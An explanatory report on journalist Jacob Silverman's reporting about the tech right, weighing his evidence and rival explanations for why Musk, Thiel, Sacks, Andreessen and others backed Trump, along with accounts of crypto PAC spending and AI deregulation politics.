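# Jacob Silverman's reporting on the tech right and AI deregulation

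## Who is Jacob Silverman, and what kind of reporting is this?

Jacob Silverman is an American journalist and author, based in New York, who writes about the politics of the technology industry and about financial fraud. Since 2022 he has mainly covered the tech right, meaning the founders, executives and investors who back right-wing politics, most visibly Donald Trump's 2024 presidential campaign. He is a contributing editor at two left-leaning American magazines, The New Republic and The Baffler, and much of his reporting appears in a third, The Nation. His book *Gilded Rage: Elon Musk and the Radicalization of Silicon Valley* came out in October 2025.

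### From social media to the tech right

Silverman's first book, *Terms of Service* (2015), was about social media and the drawbacks of constant connection. A review in Publishers Weekly's *Books by Jacob Silverman and Complete Book Reviews* called Silverman a "much-needed digital skeptic". Silverman then turned to cryptocurrency, and in early 2023 presented *The Naked Emperor*, a podcast about Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the collapsed crypto exchange FTX. The Canadian broadcaster CBC lists the podcast as the first season of *Understood* (2025). The same year, Silverman and the actor Ben McKenzie published *Easy Money*, a book about fraud in the crypto business. It became a New York Times bestseller, according to the publisher's biography in Barnes & Noble's *Gilded Rage* listing.

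Silverman had begun turning to party politics a few months earlier, in October 2022, with *The Quiet Political Rise of David Sacks* (2022), a profile for The New Republic. Sacks runs Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm, which puts investors' money into young companies in return for a share of ownership. He had just helped pay for the recall campaign in which San Francisco voters removed their reformist district attorney, Chesa Boudin. Three years later, in *Gilded Rage* (Krugman, 2025), Silverman told the economist Paul Krugman that Sacks had probably inspired the book, because Sacks was presenting the recall as a model for the rest of the country.

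Sacks was the founding chief operating officer of PayPal, the online payments company, which makes him part of the "PayPal Mafia", a group of former PayPal founders and executives who later invested and worked together. Peter Thiel, PayPal's founding chief executive, also co-founded the data company Palantir. He backed Trump early and has written for decades that democracy is not among his main values. Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, bought Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X. He spent nearly $300 million helping to elect Trump, according to *How Silicon Valley Lost Its Way*, a review of the book (Nowicki, 2025). Silverman's profile adds that not everyone in the PayPal network leans right.

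The journalist Gil Duran, introducing an interview with Silverman in The Nerd Reich's *David Sacks*, called the profile far ahead of its time in predicting Sacks's rise. That is fair about Sacks, but Silverman was much less sure about the movement. He doubted that the group could appeal to anyone outside its own circle, and he expected J.D. Vance, then running for the Senate in Ohio, to "limp over the finish line" at best.

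Much of Silverman's later work ran in The Nation, starting in December 2022 with coverage of Bankman-Fried, then of the video platform Rumble, the Republican donor Jeffrey Yass and the brief removal of Sam Altman as head of OpenAI. In *It's Official*, Silverman (2024) described technology executives rallying to Trump and Vance in the days after the July 2024 attempt on Trump's life. Vance, now vice president, worked briefly in the industry before entering politics. The New York Review of Books reports that he was in the Bay Area from 2015 to 2017, first as a biotech executive and then at Mithril Capital, a firm Thiel co-founded.

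A longer essay, *Silicon Valley's Selfish Embrace of Trump*, followed that autumn in The New Republic. One of its subjects is Marc Andreessen, who helped create the early web browser Netscape and now runs the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz with Ben Horowitz. Both men publicly backed Trump in the summer of 2024. Other writers have also covered this subject for The New Republic, including Timothy Noah, who wrote its spring 2026 cover story, *How the Tech World Turned Evil*.

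*Gilded Rage* began in early 2023 as what Silverman calls a hunch. Around the time it was published, CBC released his four-part podcast, *The Making of Elon Musk*. For The Nation, he was also investigating the investors behind World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's crypto company, and writing about Musk's AI company, xAI.

Silverman's articles from early 2026 are mostly about Musk. On February 4, The Nation published his assessment of the latest merger of Musk's companies, under a headline that called it little more than vaporware, a term for products that are announced but never delivered. By October, Musk was the world's first trillionaire, according to Democracy Now!'s *“Musk” Filmmaker Alex Gibney on Why Elon Musk Fears Democrats Will Win* (2026). That fortune fits poorly with the headline's dismissal of the merger, though it doesn't prove that the merged company's plans are sound.

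Silverman now also gives regular interviews. In Democracy Now!'s *Gilded Rage* (2026), broadcast on September 24, he applied the book's argument to AI policy, saying that the billionaires are angry that they lack free rein and that AI is one area where they want it.

Some terms come up repeatedly in the disputes that Silverman covers.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Zero-interest-rate era | The years of near-zero US interest rates after the 2008 crisis and again in 2020–22, when money for start-ups was cheap |
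| Super PAC | A US political committee that may raise and spend without limit on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them |
| Fairshake | The super PAC through which cryptocurrency companies and investors spend on US congressional races |
| Dark money | Political spending whose original donors the public cannot see |
| AI and crypto czar | Informal title of the White House adviser's post that Sacks took in Trump's second term |
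| Preemption | A federal law or policy that overrides or blocks state laws, here state laws on AI |

### How Silverman works

The people Silverman writes about seldom talk to him, but they talk constantly on X, on their own podcasts and in speeches, and he works mostly from those public statements. In Literary Hub's *Jacob Silverman on the Tech Bros' Gilded Rage*, he finds some transparency in this, since anyone can see whom these men talk to and whose ideas they value. He also draws on their older writing, citing *The Diversity Myth*, the 1995 book by Thiel and Sacks against campus multiculturalism, as evidence that their complaints have hardly changed in thirty years.

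Social media posts record what someone said and when, but they don't always show whether the person meant it. Silverman himself told Krugman that Musk might be trolling half the time.

Silverman's reporting is easier to verify when it concerns money, because anyone can check the filings he uses. His profile of Sacks did not need a source in Sacks's circle for its financial findings. Sacks declined to be interviewed, both directly and through a representative, so Silverman went through campaign filings. They showed that at one point in 2021, nearly a third of all donations against Boudin had come from Sacks. They also led Silverman to a little-noticed committee, Purple Good Government PAC, which had raised about $280,000 in the first half of 2022, including $125,000 from Sacks and his wife. The committee's treasurer had signed the mortgage on a Miami mansion bought by a company that shared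 an address with Sacks.

Such a profile can establish a person's statements, payments and associates, but it is weaker on influence. Silverman points out that Musk's peace proposal for Ukraine in October 2022 mirrored an article Sacks had published a week before. Musk praised a later piece by Sacks on the war, but the resemblance alone cannot show who persuaded whom. The profile also relies on other people's reporting, which it mostly credits. It cites The Wall Street Journal for Sacks's place in Musk's "shadow crew" and the Thiel biographer Max Chafkin for passages of Sacks's student journalism.

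An investigation tries to uncover a fact that someone has kept hidden, and Silverman's clearest example concerns the ownership of X. With help from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, a legal aid group for journalists, he went to court and in August 2024 won the release of the names of the investors behind Musk's $44 billion purchase. Nowicki lists among them the Saudi prince Alwaleed bin Talal, the Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison, the Twitter founder Jack Dorsey and the rapper Sean Combs. This is the strongest form of evidence in Silverman's work, because it comes from a document and had not been public before. The list proves who invested, but not what they wanted in return or whether they got it.

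*Silicon Valley's Selfish Embrace of Trump* is a polemical essay whose evidence varies widely in strength. Silverman carefully checked Musk's posts from 2020, found no mention of Joe Biden, and warned that Musk sometimes deletes posts. But a few paragraphs later he states flatly, without citing a document or witness, that Musk and his network changed Trump's mind about Bitcoin, TikTok and AI regulation. He is equally confident that the end of cheap money was the deciding factor in these men's embrace of Trump. An essay of this kind can make an interpretation persuasive, but its claims about cause and influence need support from elsewhere, and much of the argument over Silverman's work is about whether they have it.

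Silverman also interviews people, though more often those around the billionaires or affected by their projects. One episode of the Musk podcast features Tom Moline, a former SpaceX employee who signed an open letter against Musk's conduct. For the book, Silverman spoke to an analyst of San Francisco politics who had watched local tech donors and expected them to use the same methods nationally. Some of the material comes from declared opponents. The book quotes the Phoenix Project, a nonprofit critical of tech money in the city, on what that money was for, and the group later published a friendly interview with Silverman, *Gilded Rage* (2026). The opponents' stance does not make their information wrong, but the donors' own account of their aims comes mainly from what they chose to post.

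Silverman's spoken remarks need more checking than his articles. According to the transcript that WhoWhatWhy published in late 2025, Boudin was in office for less than a year, but according to Silverman's own profile of Sacks, Boudin took office in January 2020 and lost the recall in June 2022. The transcript also puts the crypto industry's political giving at more than $200 billion, when only a figure in the millions makes sense. The site warns that its transcripts may contain errors, so this second error may not be Silverman's.

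In early 2019, while ghostwriting for corporate clients, Silverman took a job at the biotech company founded by Vivek Ramaswamy, who later ran for the Republican presidential nomination. He told Krugman that the company had little for him to do and that he did not last long. His book also mentions the job and treats it as a lesson in how wealthy networks recruit. One critic excerpted on the review site Book Marks thought that a passage playing down Silicon Valley's inventions could read as "sour grapes from a former employee", but granted that the passage contained a neglected truth. Such a short job at a drug company seems unlikely to have given Silverman a grudge against the entire tech industry, and he has not hidden that he worked there.

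### What reviewers made of the book

Most reviews of *Gilded Rage* were favourable. Kirkus Reviews found its argument cogent. The Bulwark's *Why Our Tech Overlords Took a Hard Right Turn* credited the book with going beyond existing reporting to look for the roots of tech's rightward shift, though its reviewer was writing his own book on the Saudi money involved and shared much of Silverman's outlook. The finance writer Martin C. W. Walker, a more detached reader, observed in *The shifting politics of Big Tech* (2026) that Silverman writes openly from a left-liberal position, but still judged the account objective and thorough. Walker himself thought many of the tech billionaires backed Trump out of fear or greed, a less ideological explanation than the book's subtitle suggests.

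Reviewers' complaints are mainly about the book's structure. Silverman calls it a group biography with a shifting cast. In a mixed review for The Sunday Times, excerpted by Book Marks, Harry Lambert found that it jumps back and forth between people over 330 pages until the story loses momentum. He thought readers who wanted to know how Musk in particular changed would give up in frustration. The reviewer for the literary magazine Full Stop liked the book better but similarly found that some chapters felt like separate vignettes, and that Musk and Twitter took up space that might have gone to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jeff Bezos of Amazon.

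Admirers and critics of *Gilded Rage* nearly agree on which parts are best. Publishers Weekly singled out the local San Francisco stories, which cover Sacks's part in the recall campaigns and California Forever, a plan by venture investors to build a new city on farmland. The plan's leaders sued landowners who would not sell. Lambert preferred the portraits of lesser-known characters. A reporter with filings and court papers can add the most in these parts, because they involve fewer famous people and have had less coverage.

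Lambert had two further objections to the reporting itself. He called the book dogged, but complained about its moralistic asides and about Silverman's habit, common among modern liberals in Lambert's view, of seeing dark money behind every democratic decision he dislikes. The Boudin recall is a fair test of the second objection. Silverman shows that rich donors paid for a large part of the campaign, but voters decided the outcome, and he conceded to WhoWhatWhy that people in the city were unhappy about car break-ins and property crime. Donation records can't show how many of them would have voted the same way without the advertising.

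Lambert also objected to Silverman's distance from his subjects. He argued that public records and freedom of information requests can reveal only so much, and that the revealing book about these men will have to come from someone with access to them or to those around them. He is right about motives, because a filing shows a payment but seldom the reason for it. But access has drawbacks too, as Lambert knows. He reviewed *Going Infinite*, Michael Lewis's book about Sam Bankman-Fried, and concluded that Lewis had fallen for his subject despite having all the access a writer could want.

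## Why, in Silverman's account, did tech billionaires turn to Trump?

Silverman gives several reasons for the turn and doesn't always rank them the same way. In his autumn 2024 essay for The New Republic, he wrote that the end of cheap money was what really sent these men over the edge. In January 2026, when the Phoenix Project asked him to choose between ideology, self-interest and self-preservation, he called it a blend. His book starts the story early, with a first chapter named after December 14, 2016, when Thiel brought tech executives to Trump Tower to meet the president-elect.

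The turn looks less sharp over a longer period. Santa Clara County, a rough stand-in for Silicon Valley, voted Republican in every presidential election from 1972 to 1984, then voted Democratic in 1988, according to The New York Review of Books. Silverman told Krugman that the Valley's liberal years look like a middle period. Local companies had earlier made chips for Minuteman missiles, and investors later wanted to build weapons again.

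### San Francisco and the recall of Chesa Boudin

Boudin, a former public defender, took office promising police accountability and fewer people in prison. Business leaders, tech investors and some of his former staff soon blamed him for the city's crime and disorder. Silverman recounted in his 2022 profile for The New Republic that Sacks called Boudin "the Killer D.A." and could give unlimited money to the campaign to recall him, because San Francisco does not cap such donations. Sacks also backed the successful recall of several school board members and the failed recall of California's governor, Gavin Newsom. Garry Tan, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, put hundreds of thousands of dollars into the local recalls and into campaigns that helped conservative Democrats, according to the book excerpt in Literary Hub.

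Silverman thinks the tech billionaires developed a grievance in the city and learned from the recall how to act on it. They blamed progressives for street crime, open drug use and the difficulty of building housing, while poorer residents blamed the billionaires for high rents.

Silverman also thinks people exaggerated how lawless San Francisco was. His profile notes that California's violent crime rate rose by 6 percent in 2021 but, at 466 per 100,000 residents, was still less than half its 1992 peak. But a statewide violent crime rate is weak evidence about San Francisco, where much of the anger was about theft.

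The recall shows that tech donors had organised against progressives by 2021, but this did not immediately translate into support for Trump. Tan called himself a moderate. Sacks gave $70,223 in 2021 to Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, and backed him for president before settling on Trump. Recalls also failed at first in Los Angeles, where District Attorney George Gascón, whose policies were similar to Boudin's, survived a second attempt to recall him in August 2022.

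### The pandemic, the press and progressive politics

Silverman took the book's title from the wounded anger he hears in these men's podcasts and posts. He told Krugman that the press was mostly friendly to tech until the 2016 election, when reporters began looking harder at how Facebook and other platforms had affected the vote. He argued that executives in other industries expect critical coverage, but that Musk, Andreessen and their peers never accepted it.

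In the 2024 essay, Silverman wrote that tech billionaires saw pandemic quarantine rules as a government power grab, and that their anger spread to include Black Lives Matter, diversity programmes and campus protests. Some of the anger was personal. Musk has said that a "woke mind virus" killed his child, meaning a daughter who came out as transgender and cut ties with him. The hedge fund manager Bill Ackman has complained that Harvard turned his daughter into a Marxist.

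In January 2025 Andreessen gave a cultural explanation, telling the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he and his friends had moved right because elite universities teach students to hate America. Krugman, in *Why Big Tech Turned Against Democrats*, called this completely crazy and pointed instead to the public's loss of faith in the industry. Researchers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, had found that confidence in technology companies fell further than in any other type of institution.

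The two accounts overlap more than Krugman's tone suggests, since men used to admiration could easily blame universities and the press when they lost it. Democrats had flattered them too. Horowitz has said fondly that Barack Obama was "always interested in what business had to say".

These grievances are well documented in the men's own words, and many date from 2020 and 2021, early enough to help explain why the men began turning to Trump. They were also very common. Silverman admits in the essay that plenty of comfortable people came out of the pandemic angry, and most of them did not become major Trump donors.

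### Musk and the end of cheap money

Silverman argues that while interest rates were near zero, investors poured money into start-ups, and the men who owned shares in them became much richer and came to think of themselves as exceptional. He told the Phoenix Project that million-dollar funding rounds turned into billion-dollar ones. When rates rose in 2022, he says, the crypto boom collapsed, investors became less forgiving, and the same men became angry.

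The essay's main example is Musk. In 2020 he gave the maximum donation to a few incumbents from both parties but nothing to either presidential candidate. He told a New York Times podcast that he was undecided. He mentioned Trump in one tweet that year, to thank him for opposing California's mask rules. He also liked to advertise Tesla's perfect score on an index of gay and transgender equality, and in 2018 he told anyone who objected not to buy a Tesla.

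In August 2021 the Biden White House left Musk out of a summit of electric vehicle makers, reportedly because of Tesla's hostility to unions. The New York Review of Books counts this among the causes of his move to the right. In 2022 he agreed to buy Twitter and then tried to back out. Before he completed the purchase, the Federal Reserve raised US interest rates four times, which made the deal far riskier for him and his lenders. By March 2024 he was posting about a "battle to the death" with the woke mind virus, while describing his positions as centrist. He endorsed Trump that July, within an hour of the attempt on Trump's life.

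Interest rates seem unlikely to be the origin of Musk's turn to Trump. Silverman writes in the same essay that earlier events had shaped Musk's reactionary views well before he bought Twitter, and he doesn't explain why an overpriced deal would turn Musk towards Trump. Walker notes that Musk also had some business reasons not to support Trump, because Tesla had become profitable with the help of large electric vehicle subsidies and Trump opposed electric vehicles. The purchase probably mattered more than the cost of borrowing, since it gave Musk control of the platform where he was already arguing about politics every day.

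The same problem with dates applies to the rest of the group. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, but Thiel had been on the right since college, and Sacks was already paying for the campaign against Boudin in 2021. Figures in The New York Review of Books show that US venture funds raised $128.3 billion in 2021 and a record $173 billion in 2022, and that fundraising did not fall until 2023, when it dropped by 60 percent. Higher interest rates could have hastened the endorsements of 2024, but they cannot have started the movement. The years of low rates fit the early dates better, because they had already made these men rich enough to pay for political campaigns and confident enough to try.

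Every founder and fund manager in Silicon Valley faced the same rates, and most did not back Trump. Silverman's best explanation for the difference is social. He told WhoWhatWhy that the core of the group is a few dozen men who invest in the same companies, talk in private group chats and read the same right-wing accounts, and that they radicalised one another. That could explain why the same pressure moved some people and not others. It is difficult to prove from outside, because a friendship between two men who agree doesn't show which of them persuaded the other, or whether they became friends because they agreed.

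### Investigations, contracts and older ideas

Silverman told Krugman that some of these men turned to Trump partly to protect themselves. Before the election, he said, many of them or their investments were the subject of actual or proposed investigations. Sacks, for example, had invested in a telehealth company whose chief executive was later arrested. Musk told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he would go to prison if Kamala Harris won, though Silverman acknowledges that Musk was partly joking.

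This explanation works best for crypto, where regulators were already suing companies and Trump later reminded a group of investors how much trouble they had been in. Outside crypto it is mostly an inference, since an investor does not face prosecution simply because the head of a company he backed is prosecuted.

In his interview with Literary Hub, Silverman also stressed government business as a motive. Tech companies once sued the government over secret surveillance orders, but many investors now look for military and intelligence work. In 2023, 356 aerospace and defence companies raised a total of $7.17 billion in venture capital, The New York Review of Books reports. Thiel's Founders Fund and Andreessen Horowitz own part of Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons and has surveillance towers on the Mexican border. Trump's plans for mass deportation promised more work of this kind.

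But that boom followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine and happened under Biden, and Silverman traces the industry's surveillance work through Republican and Democratic governments since 2001. Contracts explain why investors want to be close to whoever is in power, but they explain support for Trump in particular only if the investors expected him to spend more on their companies, as some apparently did.

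Silverman also points to older ideas about democracy. Thiel funded seasteading, a plan for floating settlements outside any state's control, which has produced nothing. Balaji Srinivasan, a tech investor, promotes the "Network State", in which like-minded technologists would buy up land, take over local institutions and push out their opponents. Silverman sees two strategies here, often pursued by the same people: escaping government or, failing that, taking it over. He also cites the influence of Saudi investors. The Bulwark quotes the book's account of Horowitz in 2023 praising Saudi Arabia for having a "founder", whom one calls "his royal highness".

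Silverman has also suggested that growing up in apartheid South Africa left Musk and others comfortable with rule by an elite. This explanation is much more speculative, since many liberal South Africans also grew up under apartheid.

Ideas like these help to explain why Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 election did not put these men off. But the ideas are too old to explain a change in the 2020s by themselves. Walker points out that the writer Paulina Borsook described Silicon Valley's strong libertarian streak in 1996, when the region was already voting Democratic. Thiel, the group's best-known sceptic of democracy, did not even donate to Trump's 2024 campaign, having found the first Trump administration "crazier" and "more dangerous" than he expected.

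### Did Biden drive them away?

The main rival explanation is that the Biden administration pushed tech leaders away from the Democrats. McGillis (2026), in *How liberals lost tech*, calls this the usual account among liberals and names the economist Noah Smith and the journalists Jasmine Sun and Kelsey Piper among its proponents.

Andreessen and Horowitz gave reasons of this kind when they endorsed Trump on their podcast in July 2024. They objected to Gary Gensler, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. Gensler treated most digital currencies as securities and took crypto companies to court. They also feared AI rules. Biden's executive order of October 2023 made developers of large AI models share safety test results with the government, and Andreessen expected further rules to destroy start-ups and leave a few big companies in control, like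 an "OPEC of AI".

Antitrust enforcement was another complaint. Venture capital firms usually make their money when a start-up goes public or a larger company buys it, and Biden's regulators, including Lina Khan at the Federal Trade Commission, were slowing such purchases. Andreessen accused the White House of favouring big companies, but also objected that it would not let them buy start-ups. The New York Review of Books attributes this contradiction to the business itself, because venture capitalists want start-ups to be able to challenge Google and also want Google to be able to buy them.

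Andreessen called a Biden tax proposal "the final straw", though it had no chance of passing Congress. Households worth more than $100 million would have paid at least 25 percent on an expanded measure of income that included unrealised capital gains, meaning increases in the value of assets they had not sold. Venture capitalists normally help to set the value of the start-ups they own, and they benefit when it is high. Under the plan, the tax authorities would have made the final decision on that value, and a higher value would have meant a larger tax bill.

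Silverman replies that the turn had begun before Biden took office. He told WhoWhatWhy that the Biden years were "pretty good" for tech and that the proposed tax never became law. He accepts that some of the disputes were real, but thinks these men were mostly reacting to what they saw as the first challenge to their power.

The first half of this reply is weaker than the second. Large companies could prosper while venture capital firms struggled to raise money and sell their holdings, and many of Trump's backers were venture capitalists. An investor might also reasonably vote against a tax that hadn't taken effect if a second Biden term could revive it.

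Silverman is more convincing on timing, at least about Thiel and Sacks, but less so about those who had once opposed Trump. Chamath Palihapitiya, one of Sacks's podcast co-hosts, said in 2016 that he would throw a board member out for donating to Trump. In June 2024 he sat next to Trump at a fundraiser in Sacks's house.

McGillis divides the group in a way that fits this evidence. He accepts that Andreessen and Horowitz probably left because of Biden's policies, but argues that Thiel and those like him were hostile to established institutions long before. He quotes an email about a "broken generational compact" that Thiel wrote a year before Biden took office. Even Andreessen's case is not simple, since he had backed the Republican Mitt Romney in 2012. Within six months of blaming taxes and regulation, he was blaming universities, and he may well have meant both complaints.

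### How large is the tech right?

In September 2024 The New York Review of Books judged that Trump's supporters were still a minority of the tech elite. Besides Musk, it counted about a dozen prominent figures who had declared for Trump, while eight of the top twenty contributors to Biden's campaign had come from Silicon Valley. It called some of the coverage hyperbolic and quoted The Nation's claim that the Valley had been "fully MAGA-pilled". Smith made the same point in Noahpinion's *Understanding the new Tech Right*, joking that a list isn't very impressive if it has to count the Winklevoss twins separately. Silverman's own estimate of a few dozen men is not far from theirs.

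Later figures confirm that the industry's workforce did not follow the billionaires to Trump. Political Wire's *Democrats Try to Halt Silicon Valley’s Swing to the Right* (2025) quotes a Wall Street Journal finding that Democrats received about 80 percent of the communications and electronics industry's donations in the 2024 cycle, with a similar split at Google and Microsoft. Fortune (2025) reported that almost seven in ten Silicon Valley voters opposed Trump.

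The Washington Post's *How billionaires took over American politics* (2025) matched the Forbes list of billionaires to federal and state donation records. In 2020, billionaires who had made their fortunes in tech or finance gave about $186 million more to Democrats than to Republicans. In 2024, they gave about $509 million more to Republicans than to Democrats.

That very large swing combines two industries, and a few donors can account for much of it. Musk alone gave $294 million. The article doesn't make clear whether the 2024 figure includes him. If it does, the Republican lead without him was roughly $215 million, still a reversal from 2020. The New York Review of Books, which counted people, and the Post, which counted dollars, can both be right because a minority of the tech elite gave enough to outweigh the rest.

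Executives who made peace with Trump after he won are harder to classify. In September 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Tim Cook of Apple, Sundar Pichai of Google and Sam Altman of OpenAI attended a White House dinner where guests praised the president. Nowicki recalls that all four had previously criticised Trump or the Capitol riot. A microphone picked up Zuckerberg telling Trump that he hadn't been sure what investment figure the president wanted to hear. That sounds more like an attempt to protect his company than a sign that he had come to support Trump.

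Silverman told WhoWhatWhy that opportunism and belief tend to have the same effect in practice. That may be true while Trump is in power, but opportunists have less reason to stay with him if he loses it. According to McGillis, Sun has already noticed embarrassment and retreat in the Andreessen and Horowitz circle.

Billionaire donations as a whole showed little sign of a retreat. *Money usually wins elections* (Lake, 2026) reports a count by Americans for Tax Fairness, a progressive advocacy group, which found that about 79 percent of the billionaire money in the midterm campaign up to March 1 had gone to Republicans, with Musk the largest donor. The count covers billionaires in every industry, so it could miss a drop in donations from Musk's tech peers.

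## What did Silverman report about Thiel, Vance and crypto money?

In the summer of 2024 Silverman wrote two articles about the tech money behind the Republican ticket. *It's Official* appeared in The Nation on July 18, three days after Trump chose Vance as his running mate. A profile of Thiel followed on August 8 in Zeteo, a subscription news site. Both draw mainly on public statements and other journalists' reporting. Most of Silverman's own findings about crypto money came a year later, when he looked into two investors in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's crypto company.

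### From a Yale lecture to the vice presidency

In *He Hates Democracy and Wants To Cheat Death*, Silverman (2024) dates Thiel's connection with Vance to 2011, when Thiel spoke at Yale Law School, where Vance was a student. Thiel argued that talented people chase prestige while technology stagnates. Vance later wrote in a Catholic magazine that the talk was the most significant moment of his time at Yale. He had been heading for a legal career and realised that he dreaded it.

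In 2016 Vance joined Mithril, Thiel's investment firm, where he seems to have left little impression. *Peter Thiel gave J.D. Vance his start in venture capital* (Webster, 2024) cites a colleague who told The Wall Street Journal that he never saw Vance in the office, although a former managing director called Vance a great investor. Vance's memoir, *Hillbilly Elegy*, came out that summer, and he spent a lot of time promoting it. In spring 2017 he moved to Revolution, AOL co-founder Steve Case's firm, where he led or co-led 14 deals. He then co-founded his own firm, Narya, with significant backing from Thiel.

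Thiel's help to Vance mattered most in politics. In 2021 he introduced Vance to Trump, whom Vance had fiercely criticised in 2016. He also gave $15 million to a super PAC backing Vance's 2022 Senate campaign. Webster, citing Politico, calls this the largest sum anyone had given to a single Senate race. Trump then endorsed Vance, who won the seat.

Silverman concludes that there is "no J.D. Vance without Peter Thiel". This is hard to dispute about the Senate seat, because Vance took only about a third of the vote in a crowded Republican primary and could hardly have won without both the money and the endorsement. But Silverman also calls Thiel "singularly responsible" for Vance's rise, which goes too far. The memoir made Vance famous before Thiel spent anything on his politics, and Vance did most of his known investing at Case's firm.

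Thiel's backing did not guarantee a Senate seat. Silverman cites Chafkin's description of Vance and Blake Masters, another Thiel protégé, as "extensions" of Thiel. Masters ran for the Senate in Arizona in 2022 with Thiel's money and Trump's endorsement, and lost. He also lost a House primary in 2024.

Thiel's part in Vance's vice-presidential nomination is less clear. He had refused Trump's request for a multimillion-dollar donation, which reportedly caused a rift, and in June 2024 he said he would vote for Trump if someone put a gun to his head. Silverman notes in The Nation that Musk had reportedly urged Trump in private to choose Vance, and Sacks lobbied for him too.

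Thiel still did not donate after Vance joined the ticket, partly because he was disappointed with Trump's first term. Mathews (2024), in *How Peter Thiel's network of right-wing techies*, reports that he was also no longer convinced that money mattered at the federal level, even though his $15 million had recently helped elect a senator.

Thiel clearly sponsored Vance, but that doesn't mean he controls him. To show control, a reporter would need at least one decision that Vance made because Thiel wanted it. As a senator, Vance praised Lina Khan's antitrust work and called for the government to break up Google. His position on Google is weak evidence of independence, because Thiel has attacked the company for years. His praise for Khan is better evidence, since it put him at odds with many of the investors who cheered his nomination. Still, the two men remain close. In December 2024 Thiel's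 Founders Fund was still listing Narya as an affiliate in regulatory filings, according to Mathews, and Thiel had already given public advice on how Vance could win the presidency in 2028.

### Musk's $45 million a month

The Nation article repeats a Wall Street Journal report that Musk was committing $45 million a month to America PAC, a new super PAC supporting Trump. Fortune (2024) reported that a few days later Musk told the commentator Jordan Peterson this was "simply not true". He wrote on X that he was making some donations, but "at a much lower level", according to The Express Tribune's *Elon Musk denies $45 million monthly donation to pro-Trump PAC* (2024).

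The federal filings support Musk's claim for that summer but not for the whole campaign. He gave $75 million from July to September, an average of $25 million a month, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk has given $75 million, so far* (2024). He then gave $43.6 million in the first half of October. By election day he had spent $232 million on Trump and other Republicans, according to Daily Herald's *Elon Musk spent $277 million backing Trump and other Republicans, filings show* (2024).

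Wright and Leeds-Matthews report in *Elon Musk spent more than $290 million on the 2024 election* that Musk spent nearly $300 million in the end, about $250 million of which went to America PAC. The reported rate, which Musk denied, would have cost him $180 million over four months, so it turned out to be too low.

Silverman's article also named the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the Winklevoss twins and several PayPal veterans as backers of America PAC. However, Musk was its only donor from July to September, and Andreessen and Horowitz gave $2.5 million each to a different pro-Trump group. America PAC was in practice Musk's own operation, although Silverman described a whole class of donors starting to give. The PAC hired thousands of canvassers, spent about $19 million on House races and ran giveaways of $1 million a day to swing-state voters.

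All the presidential candidates together raised $2 billion in 2023 and 2024, according to the FEC's *Statistical Summary of 24-Month Campaign Activity of the 2023-2024 Election Cycle* (2025). Musk's spending equalled about a seventh of that.

### How Fairshake works

The crypto companies spread their money much more widely. Fairshake registered as a super PAC in 2023, and its main funders are the exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and Andreessen Horowitz. It generally supports politicians who favour pro-crypto policies, according to FactCheck.org's profile, *Fairshake*. Its two affiliates are Defend American Jobs, which backs Republicans, and Protect Progress, which backs Democrats.

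Fairshake's advertisements often don't mention crypto. In 2024 Fairshake attacked Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman running for the Senate in California, over campaign money from banks, drug makers and oil companies. Few voters have strong views on how the government should regulate digital tokens, so advertisements on other subjects probably work better. Other politicians also notice who loses, and some may decide that criticising crypto isn't worth the risk.

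Silverman reported that Fairshake had raised about $177.8 million by July 2024. Much of that money was still unspent, with $119.9 million on hand at the end of June, according to ProPublica's *Fairshake JUL MONTHLY Filings*. ProPublica's *Fairshake POST-GENERAL Filings* lists another $23.0 million raised in the period ending November 25, which puts the total for the election cycle above $200 million.

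Silverman was less careful about what the money had achieved. He wrote that Fairshake had spent millions to "successfully defeat" Porter and Jamaal Bowman, a Democratic congressman from New York. Fairshake spent about $10 million against Porter, who came third in the March 2024 primary with about 15 percent of the vote. Only the top two candidates could advance, and Adam Schiff, a fellow Democrat, and Steve Garvey, a Republican, each won about 32 percent. Schiff had much more money than Porter, and his ads helped Garvey by presenting him to Republicans as Schiff's main opponent. Porter would have had to double her vote to reach second place, so Fairshake may have hurt her but probably didn't decide the race.

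The claim about Bowman is even weaker. He lost his primary by about 17 points. Fairshake spent around $2 million against him, while a super PAC tied to the pro-Israel lobby group AIPAC spent more than $14 million.

Fairshake was just as quick to claim credit when Sherrod Brown, a Democratic critic of crypto, lost his Ohio Senate seat in 2024. It announced that he was leaving "thanks to our efforts", as White (2026) recalls in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. Trump carried Ohio by about 11 points that year and Brown lost by less than 4, so the state's Republican lean could explain Brown's defeat without any crypto money. Both Fairshake and its critics had reasons to call its spending decisive.

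### What the industry obtained

Trump called Bitcoin a scam in 2021. At a Bitcoin conference in July 2024, he promised to fire Gensler, and two months later World Liberty launched. Silverman told Krugman that Trump had done something new by taking the industry's money and policy advice and then going into business with it.

After Trump returned to office, the SEC dropped its case against Coinbase and paused its fraud case against Justin Sun, the founder of the Tron crypto network. The Justice Department disbanded its crypto enforcement team. In July 2025 Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which set federal rules for stablecoins, tokens whose issuers promise to keep them worth one dollar.

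In October 2025 Trump pardoned Changpeng Zhao, co-founder of Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. Zhao had served four months in prison over Binance's violations of anti-money-laundering law. Months before the pardon, Silverman had pointed out that Zhao was asking for one while an Emirati fund was using World Liberty's stablecoin to invest $2 billion in Binance.

The GENIUS Act is the best evidence for Fairshake's influence, since Fairshake spends on Congress, which passed the law. Lang and Price (2026), in *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins*, report that the industry helped elect dozens of friendly lawmakers in 2024 who later helped pass it. But about a hundred House Democrats voted for the law, many more than Fairshake had supported. Some may have feared becoming its next target, and others may have agreed with the bill.

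The executive branch dropped the cases and granted the pardon, but Fairshake stayed out of the presidential race. If money influenced those decisions, it more likely came from Trump's own donors and business partners.

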